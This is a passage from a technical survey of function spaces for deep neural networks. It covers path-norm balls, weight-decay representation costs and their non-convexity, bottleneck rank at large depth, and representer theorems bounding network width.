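| 10 | 1.67 | 0.0068 |
| 100 | 2 × 10^27 | 0.017 |

No function in these balls exceeds 1 on the cube, so the doubling bound is already useless at depth 10.

The improvement uses a technique that Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir published in 2018. Let S be the best correlation that any function in the ball achieves with the random signs. The technique bounds the average of e^(λS), for some λ > 0, instead of the average of S. Removing a layer still introduces a factor of 2, but now the factor multiplies the exponential. Taking the logarithm turns the product of these factors into a sum proportional to L log 2, and the best choice of λ gives the square root.

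The metric entropy behaves similarly. Specifying a function in B_L to within a root-mean-square error of ε takes at most of order (L + log d) ε^(−2) bits. Andrew Barron and Jason Klusowski proved this bound for the ReLU in 2019, using the path norm under the name "total path variation", and Nakhleh and Nowak extend it to other activations and other measures of error. The number of bits is also at least of order ε^(−2d/(d+3)), because B_L contains the two-layer ball. The exponent in this lower bound is −1.94 for 100 inputs, close to the upper bound's −2, but only −0.8 for two inputs. Closing the gap would require knowing much more about which functions the deeper balls contain.

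These bounds make it less likely that the direct theorem is optimal. For an error of ε, its construction uses on the order of ε^(−2H) nonzero weights, but describing a function in the ball to that accuracy takes only about ε^(−2) bits. The entropy therefore allows much smaller networks but doesn't prove that they exist.

### GELU and other smooth activations

In December 2020, *Some observations on high-dimensional partial differential equations with Barron data* noted that function spaces for multi-layer networks were still available only for the ReLU. The obstacle was the rescaling step, which needs a positively homogeneous activation. The GELU is a smooth relative of the ReLU, equal to t times the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. It is not positively homogeneous, because GELU(10t) is steeper than GELU(t) and also has a different shape, with a sharper bend. With the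 same limits on the weights, a space built from the plain GELU would leave out many GELU networks.

Nakhleh and Nowak solve this by including every scale. They build B_L from all the functions

σ_s(t) = σ(st)/s, for s > 0,

which have slopes of about 1 or less. A neuron GELU(10t) is then 10 times σ_10, so it is available at a cost of 10. For the ReLU all the σ_s are the same function and nothing changes.

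As s grows, the functions σ_s for the GELU converge to the ReLU. The GELU ball contains its limits, so it contains the ReLU ball. In the other direction, σ_s is an affine function plus a continuous combination of ReLU neurons, weighted by the second derivative of σ_s. The absolute value of the GELU's second derivative integrates to about 1.516, so each layer multiplies the bound on the ReLU norm by roughly this factor. The two activations therefore give the same space at every fixed depth. The ReLU norm is at most the GELU norm times a factor of order 1.516^L, which is about 64 for L = 10 before constants. For the ELU and a shifted version of softplus, the integral is 1 and the factor grows only linearly with L. The true factors may be smaller than these upper bounds.

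### Fitting finitely many data points

The representer theorem for these spaces says that, for N data points, the loss on the data plus λ‖f‖_L has a minimiser with at most N^(L−ℓ) neurons in hidden layer ℓ. As with two layers, the loss depends only on the N values of f at the data points, so some minimiser needs at most N neurons in the last hidden layer. Each of these neurons receives a function g_i from the layers below. Only the values of g_i at the data points matter, so we can replace g_i with a function of least norm in V_(L−1) that takes the same N values. Each of these replacements also needs at most N neurons, so the layer below has at most N² in total, and the argument repeats down to the first layer.

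For the GELU, the minimising network may also contain some ReLU or linear neurons, since these are limits of the scaled functions σ_s.

Some other penalties lead to narrower networks because they favour solutions in which whole neurons vanish. The nested norm limits the total weight into each neuron, which does not favour such solutions. In the proof, moreover, no two neurons in the same layer share the neurons below them, so the construction may well use more neurons than necessary.

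### With one input, depth adds at most a factor of two

Applying the ReLU to a Barron function on an interval can nearly double the variation of its slope. Repeating this estimate would allow a factor of 2 for every layer. Nakhleh and Nowak prove that the factor stops at 2. On [−1, 1], with |w| ≤ 1 and |b| ≤ 1 in the first layer,

‖f‖_L ≤ ‖f‖_2 ≤ 2‖f‖_L for every depth L ≥ 2.

Equivalently, B_L contains B_2 and lies inside 2B_2.

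With these limits, a neuron σ(wx + b) contributes max(|w|, |b|) to the path norm. Let V(f) be the total variation of the slope of f. The two-layer norm is at least V(f), as in the earlier calculation for one input, and at most V(f) + max(|u|, |v|), where the second term is the contribution of the line ux + v that f follows at the left end of the interval.

The proof uses a quantity that treats both ends alike:

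I(f) = (cost of the line at the left end) + (cost of the line at the right end) + V(f).

Then ‖f‖_2 ≤ I(f), and it remains to show that I is at most 2 on every B_L.

1. An affine function wx + b has V = 0 and the same line at both ends, so in B_1 we have I = 2 max(|w|, |b|) ≤ 2.
2. Applying the ReLU does not increase I. Suppose f is negative between two zeros, entering with slope −p and leaving with slope q, where p, q ≥ 0. The slope of f has to rise from −p to q, which contributes at least p + q to V(f). After the ReLU, it jumps from −p to 0 and then from 0 to q, which contributes exactly p + q. If f is negative from the left end up to a zero with slope q, the cost of the left line plus the variation up to that zero is at least q. After the ReLU, the left line costs nothing and a single jump of q remains. The right end works the same way.
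3. Weighted sums do not increase I beyond 2 either, as long as the absolute weights add up to at most 1, because I is a sum of absolute values and maxima of them. Uniform limits do not raise it.

Going from B_1 to B_2, from B_2 to B_3 and so on uses only these operations, so I ≤ 2 at every depth.

The two end terms are essential. For small α > 0, take f(x) = ασ(x + 1/2) − (1 − α)σ(x − 1/2), which is in B_2. Its slope goes from 0 to α and then to 2α − 1, so V(f) = 1. Applying the ReLU cuts f off where f crosses zero, which adds a third corner of size 1 − 2α and raises V to 2 − 2α. I(f) is already 2 − 2α, because the line at the right end adds 1 − 2α to V(f). As α tends to 0, the shallow norm of σ(f) tends to 2, so the theorem would fail with any constant smaller than 2.

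Consequently, the entropy gap closes when the input is one-dimensional. Every B_L then needs on the order of ε^(−1/2) bits, the same as a two-layer network, although the general upper bound allows ε^(−2).

### The norm of the sawtooth

The theorem applies to Telgarsky's sawtooth, which a deep network computes with exponentially fewer neurons than a shallow one. Applying the tent map T three times gives a function with 8 straight pieces on [0, 1], with slopes 8 and −8. The slope changes by 16 at each of the 7 kinks between them, so its total variation is at least 7 × 16 = 112. The two-layer norm is therefore at least 112, and the norm at any depth is at least 56.

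On [−1, 1], where T is zero for negative x, another kink at 0 adds 8 to the total change in slope, which raises the lower bound to 60. The shallow representation has a path norm of 120, so the function's norm lies between 60 and 120 however many layers we use. The network that stacks three tent maps has a larger path norm than the shallow one, 216 even without its biases. For k applications of T, the lower bound from the kinks inside (0, 1) is (2^k − 1)2^k, which exceeds a million at k = 10.

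The oscillation depends on each tent map stretching its input to the full interval. If we scale T to aT with a ≤ 1/2, the output stays in the first half of the interval, where the next tent is linear. Composing k copies then gives a(2a)^(k−1) T, a single tent of smaller height. Fitting T into the unit ball requires a = 1/6, so three copies give T/54.

### High frequencies along a line

The result for one input also restricts networks with many inputs. Let f be in B_L on the Euclidean unit ball, where the first-layer weights have Euclidean length at most 1 and the biases are at most 1 in absolute value. Along a line x = tξ through the centre, with ξ a unit vector, a first-layer function w·x + b becomes (w·ξ)t + b, whose slope is at most 1 in absolute value. So f restricted to the line belongs to the one-input ball of the same depth, and the slope of this restriction has total variation at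 most 2.

For example, the ripple cos(10πξ·x)/(40π) is only 0.008 high, but its slope along ξ has total variation 10, so its norm is at least 5 at every depth.

The exponential gap between two and three layers for Daniely's function survives when the sum of squared weights is replaced by the path norm, which is a real norm. Nakhleh and Nowak prove that the path norm of a depth-L network is at most (S/L)^(L/2), where S is the sum of its squared weights, including the biases of the first layer. At depth 3 the exponent is fixed at 3/2. Daniely's function has three-layer approximations whose squared weights are polynomial in d, so their path norm is also polynomial. For two layers, the least path norm is essentially half the least sum of squared weights, which Parkinson and colleagues proved is exponential in d. Nakhleh and Nowak conclude that many depth separations rely on compounded rescaling,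 because the target functions oscillate quickly. The path norm removes only the savings that need ever more layers, so their conclusion is right for the sawtooth but too broad for the separations between two and three layers in high dimension.

### Do trained networks use the rescaling?

The objection to this norm is that weight decay, the usual penalty in training, does favor rescaling across layers. For a composition of ten tent maps, the squared weights sum to only 382, but the norm exceeds a million. If training with weight decay can find such a network, a theory that treats its function as extremely complex will be wrong about which functions training tends to produce.

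Nakhleh and Nowak reply that the norm is meant to separate the effect of the nonlinearity from the effect of rescaling, which a penalty on squared weights mixes together. They add that networks with small weights keep their guarantees under this norm. If S ≤ L, the inequality above gives a path norm of at most 1, so the function lies in B_L and the sample and entropy bounds apply to it.

The condition S ≤ L in that second point is restrictive, because it requires the squared weights of a layer to add up to at most 1 on average. A layer that passes 1,000 numbers on unchanged has a sum of 1,000. The ten-tent network averages about 35 per layer over its 11 layers, and the inequality then bounds its path norm only by 3 × 10^8. So the reply justifies using the norm to study depth, but it doesn't establish that the norm describes what training favours.

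E and Wojtowytsch study gradient flow for infinitely wide networks with labelled neurons and prove that the path norm grows at most polynomially with training time. So, at least in this idealised model, gradient flow cannot quickly reach functions with an exponentially large norm.

### Where the balls might stop growing

Nakhleh and Nowak conjecture that with one input the balls stop growing at depth three, so B_3 = B_4 = B_5 and so on. The example with small α shows that B_3 is larger than B_2. They also show that, for any number of inputs, B_(L+1) equals B_L exactly when the ReLU of every function in B_L is also in B_L. Once two neighbouring balls are equal, all deeper ones are equal too, because each ball determines the next.

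The conjecture therefore reduces to whether σ(f) lies in B_3 for every f in B_3. One approach would be to find a quantity like I that describes B_3 exactly and does not increase under the ReLU. Another would be to search numerically for a function in B_3 whose positive part has norm above 1. The saturation theorem limits any growth to a factor of 2.

With two or more inputs, the pyramid shows that V_3 is a larger space than V_2, but Nakhleh and Nowak knew of no function that lies in a deeper space and outside V_3. The spaces might stop growing, grow at every depth, or approach a limit. Brunck and colleagues proved that V_3 contains every finite network, so any function in V_4 but not in V_3 would have to be an infinitely wide network. The two spaces are equal exactly when some constant C satisfies ‖f‖_3 ≤ C‖f‖_4 for all finite four-layer networks f. Their theorem implies that ‖f‖_3 is finite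 for each of these networks, but it does not bound the ratio ‖f‖_3/‖f‖_4.

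## The space induced by weight decay

The nested spaces have a true norm, but it is not the penalty that people usually apply in training. Ongie and Parhi start from weight decay and work out which function space it produces. Write ‖W‖ for the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix W. A ReLU network of depth L has weight matrices W_1, …, W_L, and the depth-L representation cost of a function f is

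R_L(f) = the smallest value of (‖W_1‖² + … + ‖W_L‖²)/L

over all depth-L networks, of any finite width, that compute f. The biases carry no penalty, and f may have several outputs.

Multiplying one layer by c and another by 1/c, with matching changes to the biases, leaves the function as it was. The sum of squares is smallest when all layers have the same norm, which gives

R_L(f)^(L/2) = the smallest value of the product ‖W_1‖ · ‖W_2‖ · … · ‖W_L‖.

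Call this product the size of f at depth L.

### Adding the limits

So far x² has infinite cost, because no finite network computes it. Ongie and Parhi extend the cost to such functions by defining R_L(f) as the smallest limit of costs along any sequence of networks that converges to f at every point. For example, on [0, 1] at depth 2, the piecewise linear function that matches x² at n + 1 evenly spaced points costs 2 − 1/n, and x² costs 2. The space F_L consists of all functions f for which R_L(f) is finite.

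The step works because networks of bounded cost share a Lipschitz bound, and so do their limits. A ReLU never increases the distance between two points, and a layer multiplies that distance by at most ‖W‖, so the Lipschitz constant of f is at most the size of f. Adding the limits does not change the lowest value of the training objective, as long as the loss is continuous.

### Deep linear networks

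Without the ReLU and the biases, a network multiplies its input by the matrix A = W_L ⋯ W_1. Any matrix turns the unit ball into an ellipsoid, possibly a flattened one, and its singular values s_1, s_2, … are the half-lengths of the axes. Rotations do not change ‖W‖, so we can treat A as diagonal and give every layer the entries s_i^(1/L). The average of the squared norms is then the sum of s_i^(2/L). A known result on matrix factorisation shows that nothing cheaper exists:

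R_L(A) = s_1^(2/L) + s_2^(2/L) + …

At depth 2 this is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. As L grows, every nonzero term tends to 1, so the sum tends to the rank.

| Matrix | L = 2 | L = 4 | L = 10 | L = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(100, 0) | 100 | 10 | 2.51 | 1.10 | 1 |
| diag(2, 2) | 4 | 2.83 | 2.30 | 2.03 | 2 |
| diag(100, 0.01) | 100.01 | 10.1 | 2.91 | 2.01 | 2 |

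A shallow linear network finds diag(2, 2) far simpler than diag(100, 0). From depth 12 on, the order reverses.

The unit ball is not convex when L > 2. At L = 4, diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) each have a penalty of 1, but their average, diag(1/2, 1/2), has a penalty of √(1/2) + √(1/2) ≈ 1.41, so it lies outside the ball. At L = 2, the average has a penalty of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and is in the ball.

### A complete space with a weaker triangle inequality

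ReLU networks have much the same structure. Running two networks side by side adds up their squared weights, so

R_L(f + g) ≤ R_L(f) + R_L(g).

For c > 0, multiplying every weight by c^(1/L) and the biases of layer ℓ by c^(ℓ/L) multiplies f by c and the cost by c^(2/L). Both rules still hold after taking limits.

These rules give a weaker triangle inequality, in which the size of f + g is at most 2^(L/2 − 1) times the sum of the sizes of f and g. The factor is 1 at depth 2, 2 at depth 4 and 16 at depth 10. Constant functions have size zero because the last bias is not penalized, so Ongie and Parhi define a quasi-norm as the larger of the size of f and the length of f(x_0), for some fixed x_0.

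Ongie and Parhi also prove that F_L is complete under this quasi-norm, and therefore a quasi-Banach space, for every depth and any number of inputs and outputs. If the members of a sequence get arbitrarily close to one another, their quasi-norms are bounded, so the functions share a Lipschitz bound and some subsequence converges at every point. The limit has a finite quasi-norm because the closure step already put all such limits into the space.

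### Why the unit ball is not convex

The matrix example does not carry over automatically, since a ReLU network might compute the average more cheaply than a linear one. Ongie and Parhi use

f(x) = (σ(x_1 + 1), 0) and g(x) = (0, σ(x_2 + 1)).

Each function has a penalty of exactly 1. The penalty is at most 1 because a network with one neuron per layer and all weights equal to 1 computes the function, and at least 1 because the function has slope 1 somewhere. Near the origin, the average of the two functions has the Jacobian (the matrix of first derivatives) diag(1/2, 1/2).

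The key lemma bounds the k largest singular values of the Jacobian of any function at almost every point:

s_1 · s_2 ⋯ s_k ≤ (R_L(f)/k)^(kL/2).

For the average with k = 2 and L = 4, the bound gives 1/4 ≤ (R/2)⁴, so R is at least 1.41. Adding the two networks in parallel attains this value. In general, the smallest possible R for the average is 2^(1 − 2/L), the same as for linear networks.

The lemma has a short proof for finite networks. On each linear piece, the Jacobian is a product of the weight matrices, interleaved with diagonal matrices whose zeros and ones mark which neurons are active. The product of the k largest singular values of a matrix product is at most the product of the same quantity for each factor. For a layer with weight matrix W, that quantity is at most (‖W‖²/k)^(k/2), because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. Applying the same inequality across layers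 then combines these bounds.

Limits are harder to handle because derivatives need not converge when functions do. For example, sawtooth functions with slopes ±1 and ever finer teeth converge to zero, but their slopes stay ±1. Integrals of Jacobian determinants do converge when a sequence of maps with a common Lipschitz bound converges. For a map from the plane to the plane, the integral of the determinant over a disk is the signed area enclosed by the image of the boundary circle, which depends only on the map's values on that circle. Mathematicians call such expressions null Lagrangians, and their convergence property extends the bound to all of F_L.

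The AI model ChatGPT-5.6 Sol Pro produced the first proof of nonconvexity, including the connection with null Lagrangians. Ongie and Parhi then rewrote the proof with the help of Claude Fable 5, which suggested stating the inequality as a separate lemma. They used that lemma to prove a result about infinite depth that they had earlier tried to prove by other means.

The theorem requires L > 2, at least two inputs, at least two outputs and a domain with nonempty interior. With a single output, the Jacobian has only one singular value, and the lemma reduces to the Lipschitz bound. Ongie and Parhi leave that case unsettled. With one output, a pair of single neurons cannot provide a counterexample, at least on a bounded domain. A two-layer network with one output can pass its result through any number of additional single neurons of weight 1, with biases that keep the values positive, without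 changing the product of the norms. So if two functions have size at most 1 at depth 2, their average has size at most 1 at every depth. A counterexample therefore needs at least one function whose size is smaller at depth L than at depth 2.

### Fitting data with N² neurons per layer

Ongie and Parhi consider minimising the loss on N distinct data points plus λR_L(f) over the whole space F_L. They prove that, under mild conditions on the loss, some minimiser is a depth-L network with at most N² neurons in each hidden layer. Conversely, if every hidden layer has at least N² neurons, any global minimum of ordinary training with weight decay is also a minimum over F_L. For 1,000 data points, the bound is a million neurons per hidden layer at any depth. From depth 4 on, these networks are narrower than those in the theorem for nested spaces.

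The proof thins out one hidden layer at a time:

1. Rescale each neuron so that its incoming weights have length 1. Its outgoing weights form a vector v_k, and its values on the data form a list of N numbers.
2. Among all choices of outgoing vectors that send the same N inputs to the next layer, take one with the smallest total length ‖v_1‖ + ‖v_2‖ + ….
3. A known theorem on this type of problem provides a solution with at most r · r′ nonzero vectors. Here r is the rank of the matrix of neuron values and r′ the rank of the matrix of inputs to the next layer. Both matrices have N columns, so r · r′ ≤ N².

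With one output, r′ is at most 1 for the last hidden layer, so N neurons are enough there.

Weight decay does not penalise the biases, so they could tend to minus infinity during the minimisation. This does not prevent a minimiser from existing, because a neuron with such a bias is eventually inactive at every data point, and a finite bias has the same effect.

Beyond depth 2, the penalty that weight decay induces on functions is not convex. If the penalty were a norm and the loss convex, the average of two best fits would also be a best fit. Without a convex penalty, the average can be worse, so some best fits may not be connected by any path of equally good functions.

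### How the spaces nest

Every function in F_L also lies in F_(L+1). To add a layer, let the old output y feed two sets of neurons, σ(y) and σ(−y), and subtract them, since σ(y) − σ(−y) = y. (Parkinson and colleagues had used this step to go from depth 2 to depth 3.) For D outputs, Ongie and Parhi obtain

R_(L+1)(f) ≤ (2L · R_L(f) + 2D)/(L + 1).

Rescaling f then shows that its size grows by at most a constant factor. For a single-output function going from depth 2 to depth 3, this factor is 2^(3/2) ≈ 2.8. On a bounded domain, one extra neuron of weight 1 is enough, so the size of a single-output function never grows with depth.

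F_3 is strictly larger than F_2 on the whole space when there are two or more inputs, because the pyramid is in F_3 but not in F_2. With two inputs, the pyramid's three-layer network has layers of norm 2, 2 and 1, so its size at depth 3 is at most 4.

With one input and one output on an interval, the spaces do not grow at all. The argument that Nakhleh and Nowak used for nested norms also works here. For a function h, let J(h) be the absolute slope at the left end, plus the absolute slope at the right end, plus the total variation of the slope. Biases do not affect J, and the same steps as before show that at every depth

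J(f) ≤ 2 · (size of f at depth L).

Since the size at depth 2 is at most J(f), an arbitrarily deep network can reduce the size of a function by at most a factor of 2. In this special case, the quasi-norm is therefore equivalent to a norm.

The sawtooth with 1,024 pieces can be represented by a wide two-layer network followed by nine single neurons that only rescale the result. This network has the same depth as the network of ten tent maps, and its squared weights add up to about 155, less than half the sum for the ten tent maps with the weights used earlier. Writing the tent as 1 − 2σ(x − 1/2) − 2σ(1/2 − x) reduces the ten-tent sum to about 137, and the inequality for J shows that no network of that depth representing the sawtooth has a smaller sum. Composition therefore uses far fewer neurons here but reduces the penalty by only about 12%. The rest of the drop from the two-layer value comes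 from spreading one large factor over many layers.

The inequality also shows that the spaces F_L do not contain every Lipschitz function, either at any single depth or in their union, which answers a question that Ongie and Parhi list as open. The sine series whose slope is a Weierstrass function is Lipschitz, but its slope has infinite total variation, so the series has infinite size at every depth. With more inputs, the same function of x_1 alone is also excluded, because restricting a network to a line never increases its size.

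### The limit of infinite depth

For linear networks the cost tends to the rank as L grows. Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, looked for the corresponding quantity for ReLU networks and used two notions of rank for a piecewise linear function f:

- The Jacobian rank is the largest rank of the Jacobian at any point where f is differentiable.
- The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which f = h(g(x)), where g has k outputs and both g and h are piecewise linear with finitely many pieces.

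On a bounded domain, Jacot proved that

Jacobian rank ≤ limit of R_L(f) ≤ bottleneck rank.

The upper bound comes from taking one fixed network for g and one for h, and connecting them with layers that copy k numbers unchanged. Each copying layer has k weights equal to 1, so its squared norm is k. As L grows, these layers dominate the average squared norm per layer, which tends to k. The lower bound holds because the sum of s_i^(2/L) over the singular values s_i of the Jacobian of f at any point is at most R_L(f).

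The two ranks agree whenever f is a linear map with an invertible piecewise linear function before and after it. They can also differ. Consider the map of the plane

f(x_1, x_2) = min(|x_1|, |x_2|) · (sign x_1, sign x_2).

The function moves every point onto the two diagonals, which form an X, and leaves points already on them fixed. Its Jacobian rank is 1 because its outputs all lie on these two lines. But no continuous function can map an X one-to-one into a line, so the original function's bottleneck rank is 2. By the theorem, the limiting cost is between 1 and 2. Jacot conjectures that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank, which would make it 2 here.

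The key lemma of Ongie and Parhi extends the lower bound to every Lipschitz function, including those that no finite network can compute. For such functions, nobody has shown that the limit exists or that a quantity like the bottleneck rank bounds it from above.

With a single output the limit carries no information. Every nonconstant piecewise linear f then has both ranks equal to 1, so the costs of the pyramid, the sawtooth and a single neuron all tend to 1. What distinguishes them is how fast they get there. Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, therefore expands the total penalty in powers of 1/L:

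L · R_L(f) = L · (rank term) + (regularity term) + (correction)/L + ….

For linear maps, the regularity term is twice the logarithm of the product of the nonzero singular values. The product is 4 for diag(2, 2) and 1 for diag(100, 0.01), so the second matrix needs a slightly smaller squared weight norm at depth 100, although it needs a much larger one at depth 10. For ReLU networks, Jacot proved that the regularity term is at least twice the logarithm of the product of the Jacobian's nonzero singular values at every point where the Jacobian has full limiting rank. Weight decay thus biases very deep networks toward functions of low rank and, among functions of equal rank, toward those with small derivatives.

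### When depth underestimates the rank

A strong preference for low rank can be harmful. A function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite data set by projecting the inputs onto a line where no two coincide, then bending the line to pass through the outputs. Jacot proved that for fixed data and large enough L, every global minimum is close to rank 1, whatever the rank of the true function.

The cost of the rank-1 fit grows with the number of data points N. If the outputs fill a k-dimensional region, a curve through N of them has a length of order N^(1 − 1/k), so the rank-1 fit needs steep slopes. Its cost is at least of order N^((2/L)(1 − 1/k)), while the cost of the true function is at most k + C/L, with C independent of N. Ignoring the constants, for k = 2 the rank-1 fit has the higher cost once N exceeds 2^L, which is about 1,000 points at depth 10 and a billion at depth 30.

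Training recovered a function's rank better than the global minima do. In one of Jacot's 2022 experiments, a network of depth 13 learned a function of rank 4 with 50 inputs and 50 outputs from 500 examples, and the activations in its middle layers had approximately rank 4. Jacot never saw gradient descent fit the data with too low a rank, even in very deep networks. In the 2023 experiments, overestimates were common, and the rank of the middle layers fell as the depth increased. Beyond depth 25, training collapsed to the zero network.

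A classifier with bottleneck rank 1 first maps every input to a point on a line. A boundary point on a line has at most two neighbouring classes, so three classes cannot meet at a point in the input space. On a task with four classes in the plane, Jacot found points where three classes meet in networks of depth 2 but not in networks of depth 9.

### Networks with linear or residual layers

Adding linear layers in front of a single ReLU layer gives a simpler case. *The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks* (Ongie and Willett, 2022) shows that weight decay on such a network acts like a penalty on a two-layer network that includes the nuclear norm of its inner weight matrix, or a Schatten norm if there are more linear layers. For example, the squared inner weights add up to 2 for both σ(x_1) + σ(x_1 − 1) and σ(x_1) + σ(x_2), but the inner matrix has nuclear norm 1.41 for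 the first function, whose neurons are parallel, and 2 for the second.

The linear layers therefore favour functions that vary in few directions, and the number of these directions is called the index rank. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models* (2023) bounds an approximate version of the index rank for the network that fits the data with the smallest weight decay penalty. The bound falls as the number of linear layers grows. The same tendency appeared in practical training, where the network may not reach a global minimum. Ongie and Parhi add that the smallest penalty needed to represent a function tends to its index rank as the number of linear layers goes to infinity. For σ(x_1) + σ(x_2) the index rank is 2 but the bottleneck rank is 1, so the limit depends on whether the extra layers contain ReLUs.

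Residual networks seem to escape the argument for low rank, because a layer that adds a correction to its input can copy the input at no cost. But they also have a matrix that reads the input in and another that reads the output out. Boix-Adsera (2025), in *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank*, computed the cost exactly for linear residual networks. With corrections made of two matrices each and a weight λ on their penalty, a singular value s costs, at infinite depth,

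s if s ≤ λ, and λ(1 + log(s/λ)) if s > λ.

For large λ, the penalties on the singular values sum to the nuclear norm. For small λ, the penalty on a singular value s barely depends on its size. With λ = 0.0001, increasing s from 1 to 100 raises the penalty only from 0.00102 to 0.00148. After rescaling, the sum tends to the rank as λ goes to 0. For residual networks with ReLUs, the corresponding limit again lies between the Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank.

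### What was still open

In their June 2026 list, Ongie and Parhi asked whether every piecewise linear function in F_L is a finite network of depth L, as is true for L = 2. We now know from the three-layer theorem of Brunck and colleagues that the answer is yes at every depth.

The remaining questions appeared to be open in early December 2026:

- Does F_L have an equivalent norm when there are several inputs or outputs? The unit ball is not convex, but it might still lie between two multiples of a convex set.
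- Is the unit ball nonconvex for functions with a single output?
- With several inputs, are the spaces strictly larger at each depth beyond 3?
- Does the cost of a piecewise linear function always tend to its bottleneck rank?

Ongie and Parhi would also like to know how R_L behaves on compositions of simple functions that each depend on only a few variables. These are the usual examples of functions that suit deep networks.

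## Spaces built by composing shallow spaces or kernels

A deep function space can also be defined by composing simple functions. Each layer of a deep network is a shallow network whose inputs are the outputs of the layer below. The most direct construction therefore composes maps f_1, …, f_l that each lie in a shallow space, giving f_l(… f_2(f_1(x)) …). Each map may have several outputs.

### Compositions of Barron functions

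*On the ability of neural nets to express distributions* extends Barron's 1993 theorem to such chains. Let f_i turn m_(i−1) numbers into m_i numbers, and let K_0, …, K_l be sets such that f_i maps K_(i−1) into K_i. The theorem has three conditions:

- The inputs lie in K_0, with any probability distribution.
- No f_i increases the distance between two points.
- Each output of f_i satisfies Barron's Fourier condition with norm at most C_i. For f_1 this must hold on K_0, and for every later map on K_(i−1) widened by a margin s.

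For every ε, there is then a sigmoidal network with l hidden layers and a root-mean-square error of at most

lε √(1 + l(2C_l√m_l + D)²/(3s²)),

where D is the diameter of K_l. The theorem puts 4C_i²m_i/ε² neurons in layer i, but the proof uses that many for each of the m_i outputs.

The proof replaces the maps with shallow networks one at a time. Suppose a network already approximates the first l − 1 maps with error (l − 1)ε. Applying f_l does not magnify this error, because f_l does not increase distances. Replacing f_l with a shallow network adds another ε. This step works because Barron's theorem holds for every input distribution, including the one that the approximate lower layers produce.

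The margin s allows for the approximate layers sending a point slightly outside K_(l−1). The few points that land further than s outside dominate the error bound. For example, with two maps of norm 10, one final output, D = s = 1 and ε = 0.01, the error is at most 0.02 on all but 0.01% of the inputs, but the bound for all inputs is 0.34. The second hidden layer alone has 4 million neurons.

The same paper composes |x|² with a one-variable function to get a function far outside Barron's class. The result is zero except on a spherical shell with radius of order √d and thickness of order 1/√d. Both |x|² and the one-variable function have Barron norms polynomial in d, but the norm of the composition is at least c^d on a ball of radius proportional to d, and a suitable choice of shell makes c as large as desired.

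A lower bound of this kind must hold for every extension F of f beyond the ball. Multiplying the gradient of F by a cutoff function g that vanishes outside the ball gives a product that depends only on f. The total amplitude of the waves in a product is at most the product of the total amplitudes, so dividing the amplitude of g∇f by that of g gives a lower bound on the amplitude of ∇F for every extension. The paper left open whether chains of n + 1 Barron functions can do more than chains of n.

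### Adding up the norms of the layers

To fit data over compositions, one needs a penalty. Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *What Kinds of Functions do Deep Neural Networks Learn?*, compose functions with finite Radon seminorm R(f). Because R ignores affine functions, they add a term for the affine part and obtain a true norm for each map with one output:

‖f‖ = R(f) + |f(0)| + |f(e_1) − f(0)| + … + |f(e_d) − f(0)|,

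where e_k has a 1 in coordinate k and zeros elsewhere. The penalty on a chain is the sum of the norms of its maps. The tent map has norm 2 + 4 = 6, so a sawtooth made of ten tents has a penalty of at most 60. Its nested path norm exceeds a million at every depth.

Parhi and Nowak fix the number of outputs of each map in advance. They prove that at least one best fit to N data points is a deep ReLU network with skip connections, which add an affine function of each map's input to its output. They bound the network's width using their theorem that a single map with one output needs at most N neurons. As in the nested spaces, one can replace each output of a map by the least-norm function with the same values at the data points, so a map with D outputs needs at most ND neurons.

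With 1,000 data points and 20 numbers passed from each map to the next, this gives 20,000 neurons per hidden layer. In an ordinary network, the weight matrix between two such layers has 400 million entries. Here it is the product of a 20,000 × 20 matrix and a 20 × 20,000 matrix, so it has rank at most 20 and 800,000 parameters.

If the norms of the outputs are computed separately and added up, one neuron that feeds two outputs contributes as much as two neurons that feed one each. Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023), in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*, use a norm that is smaller when outputs share neurons. They scale the inner weights and bias of each neuron to length 1 and add up the lengths ‖v_k‖ of the outgoing weight vectors. If two outputs both equal σ(x), a shared neuron has outgoing weights (1, 1) and adds 1.41 to the norm, while two separate neurons add 2. As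 with a single output, weight decay on a layer leads to the same norm.

For this norm, Shenouda and colleagues prove that some network with one hidden layer of at most N² neurons is optimal, where N is the number of data points, for any number of inputs and outputs. With D < N outputs, counting one constraint per output and data point gives the smaller bound ND.

They also bound the widths of deep networks using the ranks of the layers' activations on the data. The rank bound that Ongie and Parhi use to remove neurons from layers implies that a layer whose activations have rank 10 and whose outputs to the next layer have rank 20 needs at most 200 neurons, however many data points there are. Shenouda and colleagues turn this into a method for compressing trained networks. It solves a convex problem for a layer's outgoing weights and removes the neurons whose outgoing weights are all zero,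 without changing the next layer's inputs at the data points.

### Infinitely many neurons between the maps

In *Neural reproducing kernel Banach spaces and representer theorems for deep networks*, Bartolucci, De Vito and colleagues (2024) remove the preset rank limit, which they consider unnatural. A reproducing kernel Banach space is a Banach space of functions in which a small norm guarantees small values at every point. Each of their hidden layers is an infinite sequence of numbers whose squares have a finite sum. Each map after the first applies the activation function to every number in the sequence, multiplies by an infinite matrix and adds a bias. The norm of a map is the sum of the lengths of the matrix's columns plus the length of the bias vector. Each column holds one neuron's outgoing weights, so the norm of Shenouda and colleagues uses the same kind of sum. The penalty is again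 the sum of the maps' norms.

Like other sums of one norm per layer, this penalty is not a norm on the composed functions. With two hidden layers, the penalty for 1,000σ(x) is only 10 times the penalty for σ(x), whereas a norm would be 1,000 times as large.

The representer theorem of Bartolucci and colleagues covers every Lipschitz activation function. It provides a minimiser that is a finite network whose widths satisfy

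d_ℓ ≤ N d_(ℓ+1),

where d_ℓ is the number of neurons in hidden layer ℓ. The proof works back from the output, as for the nested spaces, and with one output it gives the same widths. For three hidden layers and 1,000 data points, the bound is again a billion neurons in the first layer. Heeringa and colleagues print the inequality the other way round, which would make the layers grow towards the output.

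These widths are larger than necessary. Each layer's penalty is a sum of lengths, so Ongie and Parhi's method for weight decay, which removes neurons one layer at a time, also works here. It leaves at most N² neurons in every hidden layer, or a million in this example.

### The bottleneck objection

Heeringa and colleagues object that deep networks are not compositions of shallow ones. A shallow network ends with a linear layer and begins with another, so composing two of them puts two matrices between the hidden layers where an ordinary three-layer network has one:

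```
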